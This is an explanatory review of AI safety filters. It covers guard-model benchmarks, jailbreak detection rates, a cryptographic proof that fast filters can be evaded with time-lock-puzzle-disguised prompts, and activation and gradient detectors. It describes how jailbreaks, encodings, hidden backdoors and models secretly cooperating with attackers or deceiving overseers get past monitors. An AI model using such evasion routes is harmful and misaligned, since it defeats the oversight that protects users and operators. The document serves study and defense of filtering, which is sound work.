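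These rankings depend on the settings. In loose mode, the larger Qwen3Guard would have caught 82.3% of the harmful prompts instead of 94.9%. The general models' results also depended on their instructions. In a separate trial, replacing a one-line question with a longer instruction cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 94% to 86% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from about 75% to 85%.

The false positive rates are less reassuring than they look because the test used only 300 harmless prompts. A filter that flagged none of them could still have a true false positive rate as high as 1.3%. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, that rate would produce about 13,000 false alarms and roughly 95 correct alarms. Waibl and colleagues also chose plainly harmless prompts, which are easier to classify than borderline ones.

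Other tests give much higher rates. *Exstill* (2026), a paper by developers of a rival guard, compares guards on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks. On one of its two measures of false alarms, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and two sizes of Qwen3Guard had rates between 17.8% and 29.2%. Competitors have a reason to publish such figures, but the rates are so far above zero that the choice of harmless examples probably matters a great deal.

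A guard's detection rate also depends on the harmful examples used to test it. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* combined four datasets, covering material from profanity to health misinformation. A Qwen guard with 4 billion parameters caught 84% of the unsafe content, while larger guards, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, missed up to 75%. But gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 89% of the prompts that Waibl and colleagues used.

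### Jailbreaks and unfamiliar prompts

Jailbreaks were much harder to judge than direct requests. Waibl and colleagues put both harmful and harmless requests into jailbreak form and counted each harmless one that a filter flagged as a false positive. They tested general models and small detectors built to spot jailbreaks, but not Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard. The median false positive rate was 50.4% for the jailbreak detectors and 14.2% for the general models. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the harmful prompts and flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones.

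The specialised detectors seem to respond more to the form of a jailbreak than to the request inside it. That may be acceptable to an operator who wants to block every jailbreak attempt. But it makes the detectors less useful for finding harmful requests, because someone can ask for something harmful without using a familiar jailbreak.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Young compares accuracy on the two sets for nine of the guards, and all nine did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. Qwen3Guard-8B had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts or very similar ones.

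The drop is hard to interpret because the new prompts were both unfamiliar and harder to judge. Most presented a request as business or research, without openly harmful words. One of Young's examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access. Many operators would want a model to answer that, so some of the apparent misses may be disagreements about policy. The drop is consistent with Karne's finding that guards catch far fewer requests when the wording is indirect.

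Young also found that two of the guards, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, wrote ordinary replies instead of verdicts in 11% and 14% of cases, respectively. Some of those replies contained the harmful material that the prompt had requested. A guard built from a chat model can still respond to instructions in the text it is supposed to judge. An operator can limit the damage by blocking any request for which the guard fails to return a valid verdict, and by never showing the guard's output to the user.

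### Less common languages

Llama Guard's training examples were all in English, and Inan and colleagues did not guarantee its performance in other languages. Later guards cover many more languages, but not equally well. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard with 0.8 billion parameters that its developers tested on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. The guard missed 4.6% of the harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi. The developers had used its failures on this test to design extra training examples, so it may do worse on conversations unlike these.

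The loss isn't always that large. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Across five small general models used as guards, the average catch rate fell by only about one percentage point in Swahili and Amharic, and the false positive rate rose by about the same amount. Despite these small average changes, one model with 4 billion parameters changed its verdict on about 11% of cases when the language changed to Swahili or Amharic. Two more capable models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B, showed no shift in any group of languages.

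### When the guard is weaker than the model

A protected model may understand text in a rare language, or in a cipher, that its guard can't. This gap arises because operators usually want a small, fast guard, while users want the protected model to be as capable as possible.

Mariaccia and colleagues found that specialised filters often failed when a harmful request was in a simple encoding such as Base64, which writes ordinary text as a string of letters and digits. A guard may also miss the danger in a chemistry question written in ordinary text because it lacks the knowledge of chemistry needed to recognise it.

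A request that the guard can't interpret is dangerous only if the protected model can interpret it. Waibl and colleagues found that most filters missed prompts drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters, with a median catch rate of 43% for the specialised detectors and 10% for the general models. They didn't give these prompts to a protected model, so some of the misses might have been harmless because the model couldn't have read the request either. The catch rate alone doesn't measure the gap between what a particular guard and a particular model can interpret.

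### What a larger guard can fix, and what it costs

A larger guard should be able to interpret more of the text that the protected model can. It still needs no access to that model, so it keeps the advantages of a separate filter.

The Qwen team's results suggest that a larger guard model helps most where the text is hard to interpret. On a test of harmful prompts, moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the largest raised the F1 score from 90.2 to 92.1 in English and from 72.2 to 83.9 for a group of 30 less prominent languages. OpenAI's two guards show a similar pattern on general-knowledge questions, although these test their ability as chatbots, not as filters. At the highest reasoning level, the 120-billion-parameter version scored about 4 points higher than the 20-billion one in French and 8 points higher in Yoruba.

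On ordinary English prompts, a larger guard model may perform little better than a smaller one. OpenAI's larger guard scored 79.3 on ToxicChat and its smaller one scored 79.9. When OpenAI gave them several policies at once and required every verdict to be right, the larger guard succeeded on 46.3% of items and the smaller on 43.6%.

Size didn't reliably help with jailbreaks either. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of general models, each from the same family. The newer or larger model had fewer false positives in five of the pairs, but it rarely caught many more attacks. For example, GPT-5.2 flagged 15.9% of harmless prompts and caught 90.5% of attacks, while GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% and caught 86.4%. A lower false positive rate is still useful because it may let an operator make the filter stricter. The models in this test gave only yes-or-no answers, so the results don't show how many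 more attacks the newer or larger ones would have caught at equal false positive rates.

The price per request is small but adds up. GPT-5.2 cost about $490 per million prompts, and having it check the answers too would add about $950 per million. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard cost about $130 per million prompts when it handled them one at a time, and about $4 when the server processed many at once. Most of the test prompts were a sentence or two long, but real conversations can run to thousands of words, so the cost in use could be much higher.

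The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how much compute a guard needs. *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* has 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion at a time, according to Microsoft's catalogue page for the model. But a guard that writes out its reasoning has to generate many tokens before its verdict, while Llama Guard needs only one for its score. Users may also notice the delay. GPT-5.2 took about a second to judge a prompt, more than five times as long as Qwen3Guard.

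OpenAI uses a reasoning guard of this type, called Safety Reasoner, on its own products. In some launches, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of the total computing power. To use less, OpenAI has small classifiers pick out the relevant content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. This brings back part of the mismatch, because Safety Reasoner doesn't review content that the weaker classifiers miss.

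An operator could use a second copy of the protected model as the guard. The guard would know the same languages, ciphers and technical material as the protected model, and would cost less to run if it returned only a short verdict. But it would also have the same blind spots, and the operator would need a new guard each time the protected model improved.

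## A proof about the limits of filters weaker than the model

A guard as capable as the model it protects is expensive, so it matters how much weaker a guard can be and still be reliable. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) partly answers this with a mathematical proof that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The paper also makes the broader claim that nobody can make an AI system safe by putting its intelligence in one program and its judgment in another.

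### The filter, the users and the model

The proof starts with a language model that gives harmful answers to some prompts. It represents honest users as an innocent prompt generator, a program that writes prompts with harmless answers. Like a language model, this program picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities. An adversarial prompt generator turns a harmful request into a prompt that resembles the innocent ones.

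The filter receives each prompt and either blocks it or passes it on. Its builders have black-box access to the model, which means they may send it prompts and study its answers but cannot examine its weights or activations. Once in use, the filter is input-only, which means it judges the prompt alone. It also has to accept nearly all innocent prompts, because otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

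Finally, the filter has to be much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this as realistic in the revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026). They point out that guards such as Llama Guard 4 are much smaller than models such as GPT-5, partly to limit delay and cost.

### Time-lock puzzles

The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can read after a set amount of computation, but not much sooner. The sender can make the puzzle quickly.

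The original puzzle uses repeated squaring modulo a fixed number, which means keeping only the remainder on division by that number after each squaring. For example, starting with 2 and working modulo 77, the first two squarings give 4 and 16. Squaring 16 gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 25. Three more squarings give 9, 4 and 16, so the answer after six squarings is 16.

Squaring 2 six times gives 2 to the power 2⁶, or 64. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 has a shortcut, because the powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. They can divide the exponent 64 by 60, keep the remainder 4, and work out 2⁴ = 16.

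A real puzzle consists of a random number r and a modulus n, which is the product of two large secret primes p and q. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

where t is the number of squarings. The sender uses this solution as a key to encrypt the message. Because the sender knows p and q, they can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). If n has 2,048 binary digits and t is a billion, the sender needs roughly 4,000 multiplications at most, and everyone else needs a billion squarings.

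The toy version is easy to break because anyone can factor 77, and the sequence 4, 16, 25, 9 repeats after four squarings. As far as anyone knows, neither shortcut works with large random primes. Extra computers don't seem to help either, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, explains that the puzzle therefore limits how many steps someone can take in sequence, not the total work they can do.

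The theorem assumes that the squarings have no shortcut, which decades of experience support but nobody has proved. A quantum computer could break this puzzle. Cryptographers have designed other puzzles that may withstand quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with every time-lock puzzle.

### The main theorem

A generator makes random choices as it writes a prompt, and those choices amount to a long string of random bits. In the proof, the adversarial generator replaces that string with a puzzle and an encrypted request, disguised so that the whole string seems random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. The resulting prompt is as ordinary as any other. The model in the proof can recover the string from the prompt, solve the puzzle and answer the request, but the filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle.

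This is why the innocent prompts need enough variety. A generator that picks among four equally likely prompts uses only two random bits, far too few to encode a puzzle.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Under that assumption, for any innocent generator with enough variety, there are an adversarial generator and a new model that answers a disguised request almost exactly as the original model would have answered the plain one. On innocent prompts, the new model almost always behaves like the original. A much faster filter can tell disguised prompts from innocent ones only slightly better than by guessing, and this tiny advantage shrinks as the puzzle's numbers get longer.

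Such a filter therefore blocks disguised requests at almost the same rate as innocent prompts. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it catches only about 0.1% of disguised requests. A cascade has the same problem if its first stage is a fast filter. If that filter sends 5% of innocent prompts to the stronger second stage, it would also send only about 5% of disguised requests, so the second stage would do no better than if it checked a random 5% of all prompts.

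"Much faster" has a precise meaning here. If the model can take about t steps for each token, the theorem covers filters limited to fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. If ε were one half and the model could take a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to fewer than about a million steps, but not a filter allowed a billion, a thousandth of the model's number. Ball and colleagues conclude in the revised paper that the resources spent on safety must match or exceed those spent on capability, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

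Parameter count is also a poor measure of this gap. A larger model does more work for each token, but much of that work happens in parallel, which doesn't help with a time-lock puzzle because its steps must be done one after another. A small guard that reasons at length before its verdict may take more consecutive steps than a huge model that answers immediately. Against this kind of puzzle, gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning could matter more than its size, and Llama Guard would be at a disadvantage because it decides with a single token.

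### Stronger filters, answers and rewriting

Ball and colleagues extended the result to other kinds of filter, but each extension needs its own assumptions. Several of the extensions cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the cryptographic key's length. In practice, this includes any filter that can't break strong encryption.

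| What the filter does | Filters that fail | Cryptographic assumption | What else the proof needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | A model built to solve the puzzles |
| Checks prompts | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions exist | A model that shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Checks prompts | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists | A model with its own public key |
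| Checks answers | All efficient ones, even if slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | A model and a measure of harm, both built for the proof |
| Rewrites prompts | All that run in polynomial time and make only certain edits | An undetectable watermark survives those edits | A model that shares a secret key with the attacker |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes that such functions exist. If they do, an attacker who shares a secret key with the model can encrypt a request so that even a filter far stronger than the model can't detect it. For a single request, the proof doesn't need this assumption, because the attacker can combine the request with secret random bits and never reuse them.

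With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. So the attacker and the model don't need to share a secret, and the filter can have the public key too. But in both cases the model has to cooperate with attackers, which Ball and colleagues acknowledge may be uncommon.

The theorem about answers applies to response-based filters, which receive both the prompt and the answer and may run for longer than the model did. Harm is defined by a separate measure that represents what eventually happens in the world, which neither the model nor the filter can access. Ball and colleagues proved that for any model, there are another model and a measure of harm for which the filter cannot distinguish the new model's harmful answers from ordinary ones.

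As Ball and colleagues point out, the theorem matters only if harm is hard to recognise, because otherwise an output filter is trivial to build. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Instructions for making a weapon are usually much easier to recognise, so the theorem is a weaker objection to the exchange classifiers that companies use against weapons advice. It could still apply if an answer's contents were hidden so that recovering them took a computation that the user would do but the filter would not.

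The last theorem covers filters that change a prompt before passing it on, such as the paraphrasers an operator might use instead of network normalisation. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in text that a program with the right key can detect. If a watermark survives a certain set of edits, the attacker can put it in a prompt, and the model can still detect it after the filter makes any of those edits and respond with a harmful answer. No known watermark survives every possible edit, so the theorem may not apply to a filter that rewrites prompts more heavily.

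### From one possible model to real ones

Journalists interpreted the main result much more broadly. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) said the result should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. In the same article, Gluch said the original question was whether people can align language models from outside without understanding how they work inside, and that the answer was no.

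The theorem proves that a specially built model is vulnerable, but it doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to jailbreaks, as Marinov and Fitzgerald point out in the notes on Gluch's lecture. The vulnerable model is a new program wrapped around an ordinary model. The program has built-in information about how the ordinary model chooses its words, contains a list of harmful requests, and checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle that leads to one of them. Ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce all of that by accident.

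Ball and colleagues have a good reason to think one such model is enough. Someone who filters a model without seeing inside it can't know which model it is, so their method has to work for every model, and a single exception defeats the guarantee. Ball and colleagues conclude that a government auditor should have access to a model's weights.

This argument is strongest for an outsider who distrusts the company behind the model. A company that guards its own model knows how it trained the model and can test the filter with it. The company only needs a filter that works for that one model, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

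The 2025 version also defends artificial examples with a case from the history of computer security. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that handle digital money. The flaw had previously seemed like a theoretical edge case. The theft is a reason to take contrived attacks seriously, but one example doesn't show how often they happen in practice.

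The theorem also doesn't predict how many harmful prompts a real guard will miss. Small guards failed on Base64 in earlier tests probably because they couldn't read it, not because they lacked the computation, since decoding Base64 takes very little. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same asymmetry between filters and models in deployed systems.

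### Can judgment be separate from intelligence?

The claim that intelligence can't be separated from judgment appeared in the title and abstract of the 2025 paper. The revised version has a plainer title and discusses the claim only in an appendix. The claim is hard to derive from the main theorem, which doesn't rule out a separate judge as powerful as the model.

Ball and colleagues gave two reasons for setting aside filters as capable as the model. If such a filter were trustworthy, people could use it and discard the model. The filter would also need to be aligned, so the original problem would return. Marinov and Fitzgerald add that even a filter this capable might fail on prompts designed specifically against it.

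The first reason is flawed because answering a request is different from judging it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' test of Mistral-7B suggests that a copy of a model can be a useful judge even though it is no more capable than the original. The second reason is harder to dismiss, because an operator who distrusts a model has little reason to trust its copy.

The theorems about shared and public keys cover filters as powerful as the model, but only when the model secretly cooperates with attackers or has a built-in way to read their encrypted requests. For an honestly trained model, the proof is better evidence about how much computation a reliable filter needs than about whether the filter's judgment has to be part of the model.

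### The dispute over a non-agentic guardrail

Ball and colleagues direct their claim partly at a proposal by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The paper describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals and take no actions, which separates intelligence from agency. One of its uses would be as a guardrail that checks an AI agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out.

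Ball and colleagues object that a guardrail weaker than the agent can't reliably block all harmful prompts by checking them, as the theorems on prompts imply. A stronger guardrail could also fail, because the theorem about answers covers filters stronger than the model. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted agent, since the trusted guardrail would have similar abilities at a similar cost.

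One possible reply is that the guardrail might predict the effects of a plan as well as the agent can, but lack the goals and training needed to carry out long tasks. The strength of this reply depends on how hard it would be to turn a system that predicts well into one that acts, and the cryptographic proof has no bearing on that.

The theorem about prompts is also a poor match for a guardrail that checks the agent's proposed actions, because such a guardrail doesn't have to work out what a disguised prompt means. The theorem about answers is more relevant, but it applies to actions whose harmful effects no efficient program can predict.

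Ball and colleagues also argue that judging harm sometimes requires agency, because there may be no way to find out what an action does except to carry it out. That may be true of some actions, but it is an odd reason to give a guardrail agency, since a guardrail is meant to stop harmful actions before they happen. Blocking every doubtful action wouldn't solve the problem either. The harmful actions in the proof look exactly like the ordinary ones, so the guardrail would have to block nearly everything the agent proposed.

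### Filters that wait for the model to do the work

The main theorem applies to a filter that has to judge the prompt before the model has solved the puzzle, whereas a response-based filter can wait for the model's answer. In the proof, the model answers a disguised request as it would answer the plain one, so the harmful answer appears in ordinary text. An exchange classifier that recognises such answers could block it without solving the puzzle. To get past this classifier too, the attacker would need an answer whose harm is hard to recognise.

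An activation probe that runs during generation might avoid the gap in a similar way. The theorem's limit on fast filters assumes that they receive only the prompt, but a probe also receives the results of the model's computation. In the proof's construction, the new program ends by running the original model on the plain request. A probe attached at that point would receive the same activations as if the user had asked openly, so it could catch a disguised request as often as a plain one.

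However, the probe has to keep running as the model generates text. If it runs only at the last token of the prompt, a model that decodes the request while writing its answer won't have finished decoding it. An exchange classifier that reads the model's written reasoning could also use what the model has decoded, provided the model writes it out.

This argument shows only that the main theorem doesn't rule out such a probe. The probe still has to recognise harm in the activations, and Karne and Mishra and colleagues found that existing probes tend to miss requests that the model would answer. A model built to deceive its overseers might represent a decoded request in a form that was absent from the probe's training data. And if the harm comes from consequences that the model hasn't worked out, its activations may contain no sign of them.

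In the revised paper, Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires access to the model's architecture and weights. But a proof that filters can fail without this access doesn't show that they will succeed with it. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes how a developer who builds a machine learning system for a client could include a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that gives unauthorized abilities to anyone with the secret key. If cryptography can hide such a mechanism inside a network, an auditor with access to every weight could still miss it.

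## Research detectors that use predicted answers, gradients and hidden states

Academic researchers usually work with open models, so they have the access to weights that Ball and colleagues want auditors to have, and they have used it to build many jailbreak detectors. In the paper on Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) by Zhang and colleagues, 14 of the 20 filters compared use the protected model's token probabilities, gradients or hidden states. Hidden states are the activations that each layer passes to the next. Most tests of these detectors use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they may not show how well a filter would work on a much larger commercial model.

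### Predicting whether the model will refuse

Safety-trained models tend to begin refusals with the same few words, such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". A filter can add up the model's probabilities for the tokens that usually start a refusal. This takes no extra pass through the model, and the filter can block the request before the user receives any output.

The combined probability of refusal words can reveal a jailbreak even when the model answers it. Suppose this probability is 5% after a jailbreak and 0.01% after an ordinary request. The model would usually answer the jailbreak, but a filter that blocks anything above 1% would stop it every time. However, if the jailbreak makes the model entirely willing to answer, refusal words become as unlikely as they are after an ordinary request, and the filter can't detect it. Mishra and colleagues found much the same weakness in filters that read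 activations.

A complete draft answer gives the filter more evidence, but a model has to write it first. Cai and colleagues reduced the computation needed by having small models write the drafts. Their guard model judges the content of the drafts, so it can still flag a request when no draft contains a refusal. The method depends on the same jailbreaks working on both the small models and the large one. If only the large model can decode a request, the drafts will probably be harmless.

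Earlier methods, from 2023 and 2024, tested how stable the model's answer was. Automated attacks often produce jailbreaks that work only in one exact wording, so changing a few characters can turn a harmful answer back into a refusal. SmoothLLM randomly alters several copies of a prompt and checks the answers, and JailGuard measures how much the answers to altered copies differ. Each copy requires another answer from the model. Gradient Cuff measures how sharply the share of refusals changes when the prompt changes slightly. With ten samples for the original prompt and ten for each of ten altered versions, it would need 110 answers, although each would only have to be long enough to show whether the model refused.

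Results for these methods vary widely depending on which harmless prompts the test uses. On Llama-2, Zhang and colleagues found that SmoothLLM caught 95% of the jailbreaks from one automated attack while flagging 6% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a set of plain written instructions. When the harmless prompts included real chatbot messages, SmoothLLM did little better than guessing on the same attack. Gradient Cuff showed a similar drop.

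### GradSafe

GradSafe, from 2024, works without generating an answer. It adds the word "Sure" after the prompt, as if the model had begun to comply, and calculates the gradients of that word's probability with respect to the model's weights. A safety-trained model is unlikely to begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure", and the weight changes that would make it do so tend to be similar across harmful requests.

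The detector compares the new prompt's gradients with the average gradients of a few known harmful prompts. It uses only the parts of the model where harmful and harmless prompts differ most. For each part it calculates the cosine similarity,

cos(g, r) = (g · r) / (|g| |r|),

where g is the new prompt's gradient and r is the reference. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. GradSafe averages these similarities and flags the prompt if the average is above a threshold.

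Computing the gradients takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the model. The backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, but the two together take much less than generating a hundred answers. However, a full set of gradients contains as many numbers as the model has weights, and the software that serves language models to the public normally runs only forward passes.

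Researchers usually evaluate such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Across ten kinds of attack, Zhang and colleagues found that GradSafe averaged 0.81 on Llama-2 but 0.38, which is worse than guessing, on Vicuna, another open model.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) retested GradSafe with almost the same attacks and got 0.94 on Llama-2 and 0.81 on Vicuna. Most of the gap probably comes from how each group set up the detector and chose its harmless prompts. A poor score in another group's comparison is therefore weak evidence against a method.

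### HiddenDetect and Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

HiddenDetect (2025) measures the cosine similarity between the model's hidden states at the last token of the prompt and a direction that represents refusal. This direction is derived from answers that start with words like "Sorry". The detector uses the hidden states from a chosen group of layers and flags the prompt if the similarity is high. It needs only the forward pass that the model makes anyway.

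In effect, HiddenDetect looks for signs of a refusal before the model produces one, so it can fail when a jailbreak removes those signs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its average AUROC ranged from 0.58 on Llama-3 to 0.90 on Vicuna. HiddenDetect did better on LLaVA, a model that also takes images, averaging 0.93 on three sets of image-based jailbreaks.

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), developed by Zhang and colleagues, compares a new prompt's hidden states with those stored from 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer, it ranks all 1,600 references by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless references.

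If those ten references are the closest, they hold positions 1 to 10 and their average is 5.5. If four harmful references are closer than any of the ten, the ten hold positions 5 to 14 and their average is 9.5. Doing this at every layer gives a list of averages, which Zhang and colleagues call the prompt's trajectory. They train an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, on the trajectories of harmless prompts only. MTK flags a new prompt if its trajectory is unusual enough.

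The idea is that a jailbreak contains both a harmful request and some wrapping that gets the model to accept it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the hidden states it produces therefore tend to resemble those of harmful requests in the middle layers and those of harmless requests in later layers. A detector that uses only one layer can miss this shift. Training MTK requires the 800 harmful requests but no examples of jailbreaks.

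MTK requires no extra pass through the model either. It makes about 51,000 comparisons per prompt for Llama-2, which has 32 layers, but these take only a few per cent of the arithmetic the model needs to process one token.

The table shows some of Zhang and colleagues' results. For comparison, it includes SelfDefend, which they ran with a GPT model as a separate judge. The AUROC column gives the lowest and highest averages across four protected models. The other figures are for Llama-2 and one automated attack, with each detector set to flag about 5% of Dolly prompts. Alarming but harmless prompts are requests such as how to make a bomb-shaped cake.

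| Detector | Extra work for each prompt | Average AUROC | Jailbreaks caught | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Several answers | 0.54–0.81 | 95% | 4% |
| Gradient Cuff | Many short answers | 0.43–0.67 | 90% | 12% |
| GradSafe | A forward and a backward pass | 0.38–0.81 | 71% | 9% |
| HiddenDetect | Almost none | 0.58–0.90 | 83% | 6% |
| MTK | Comparison with 1,600 stored prompts | 0.92–0.95 | 95% | 2% |
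| SelfDefend | A verdict from another model | 0.84–0.86 | 99% | 55% |

MTK's reference bank included 200 alarming prompts from the same benchmark as the test, which gave it some advantage on those prompts. When Zhang and colleagues added such prompts to the other detectors' training data, those detectors raised fewer false alarms, but most also caught fewer jailbreaks.

SelfDefend's AUROC varied less across the four models than GradSafe's or HiddenDetect's, even though it had no access to the models' internals. But it flagged more than half of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

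GradSafe and HiddenDetect caught no more than 12% of the jailbreaks by Zhang and colleagues' simulated attackers with full access, while MTK caught 76% on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna. An attacker who can calculate how each small change affects a detector's score can improve an attack step by step. MTK's rankings don't allow that calculation, so the simulated attackers had to approximate it, and someone with a better approximation might succeed more often.

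### What the detectors learn

A detector trained on hidden states may score well by learning how harmful prompts are usually phrased, without learning what makes them harmful. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security*, using activation probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones, with at most 500 prompts from each.

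When the test prompts came from the same two sets, every probe was more than 98% accurate. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful prompts not used to train the probes, accuracy was tested again. The best probe caught 43% of AdvBench, and several caught less than 3%. Larger models didn't help. With the same training data, a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 caught 17% of AdvBench, compared with 42% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

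Wang and colleagues also tested what the probes had learned. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar data, with most results above 95%. This shows that the training sets were easy to tell apart, so a probe had no need to learn anything deeper, but it doesn't by itself show that the probes relied on the same words.

The next experiment, which is stronger evidence, used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts without changing their meaning, the probes' accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the original phrasing had been enough to trigger most of the false alarms.

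The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained a threatening word, such as one asking how to "kill" (stop) a Python program.

Wang and colleagues told three of the protected models to classify the prompts as safe or unsafe, and each correctly identified at least 96% of those in AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes failed to use this ability, possibly because a model doesn't fully assess whether a request is harmful unless something in the prompt calls for that judgement.

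Prompted probing may help with this. The filter asks the model a question about the text and then applies a probe to the activations, which takes an extra pass through the model. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends this method when enough computation is available, because it needed less training data and generalised well. The paper also found that simply asking the model was a reasonable baseline, but that probes could do substantially better with enough training data.

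The amount and variety of training data may also explain much of the failure in *False Sense of Security*. In a study presented at an ICML interpretability workshop, researchers trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect "high-stakes" interactions, where the text suggests significant harm could follow. On varied real conversations, the probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, about as good as medium-sized language models used as monitors. The task differed from the one in *False Sense of Security*, but the result shows that a probe can work well on data unlike its training data.

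*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) allows a closer comparison because one of its models was the same 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Fomin combined 18 datasets totaling 105,000 prompts and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. Fomin's probe for that model caught 91% of AdvBench, while Wang and colleagues' two probes caught 15% and 42%. On HarmBench, Fomin's probe caught 43%, compared with 8% and 29% for the other two.

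Some of this improvement came from training on similar material. AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other, and when Fomin left both out of training, the catch rate on the two fell from 71% to 45%. More varied data helped, but the probe still did poorly on a category of harm that was missing from its training examples.

Fomin also found that ordinary tests can easily overstate how well a probe works. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when it was tested on datasets left out of training. A simple classifier using only the activations could identify a prompt's dataset 89% of the time, so a probe can learn that prompts from one source are harmful without learning why. Fomin tried seven standard ways of preventing this, and none closed the gap between the two scores.

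*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 paper, reported more favourable results for probes when it compared them with strong text classifiers. The probes were about as accurate, had low false positive rates and generalised about as well. They also resisted adversarial attacks better at every level of attacker access. The two kinds of filter made uncorrelated errors, so using both could catch more than either alone. Anthropic later found something similar with a production probe, but Karne found that probes and guards tended to miss the same requests.

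These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that attackers with full access could defeat several internal detectors, since a probe can be harder to fool than a text classifier and still be easy to fool. Wang and colleagues studied a different problem, in which probes fail on unfamiliar prompts that nobody designed to deceive them. Their probes were trained on such narrow data that the results are better evidence of flaws in how people train and test probes than of what hidden states contain.

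### Thresholds and reference data

A detector can rank prompts well and still miss most attacks once someone chooses a threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues examined this with MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a simple probe on the four models Zhang and colleagues had used. They assumed the attackers used published jailbreaks and did not try to evade the detectors.

Each threshold was first set to flag 5% of Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, MTK flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts at the same thresholds, depending on the model. The ways people write to chatbots are more varied than the Dolly prompts.

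Setting the threshold with ToxicChat prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but MTK then caught far fewer attacks. On Llama-2, its average catch rate across twelve sets of attacks fell from 97% to 57%. On the other models it was between 55% and 74%.

A false positive rate of 5% may be acceptable for the first stage of a cascade, but not for a filter that blocks requests by itself. When the false positive rate was limited to 1%, MTK caught 13% to 37% of attacks, and no internal detector caught more than 42% on any model.

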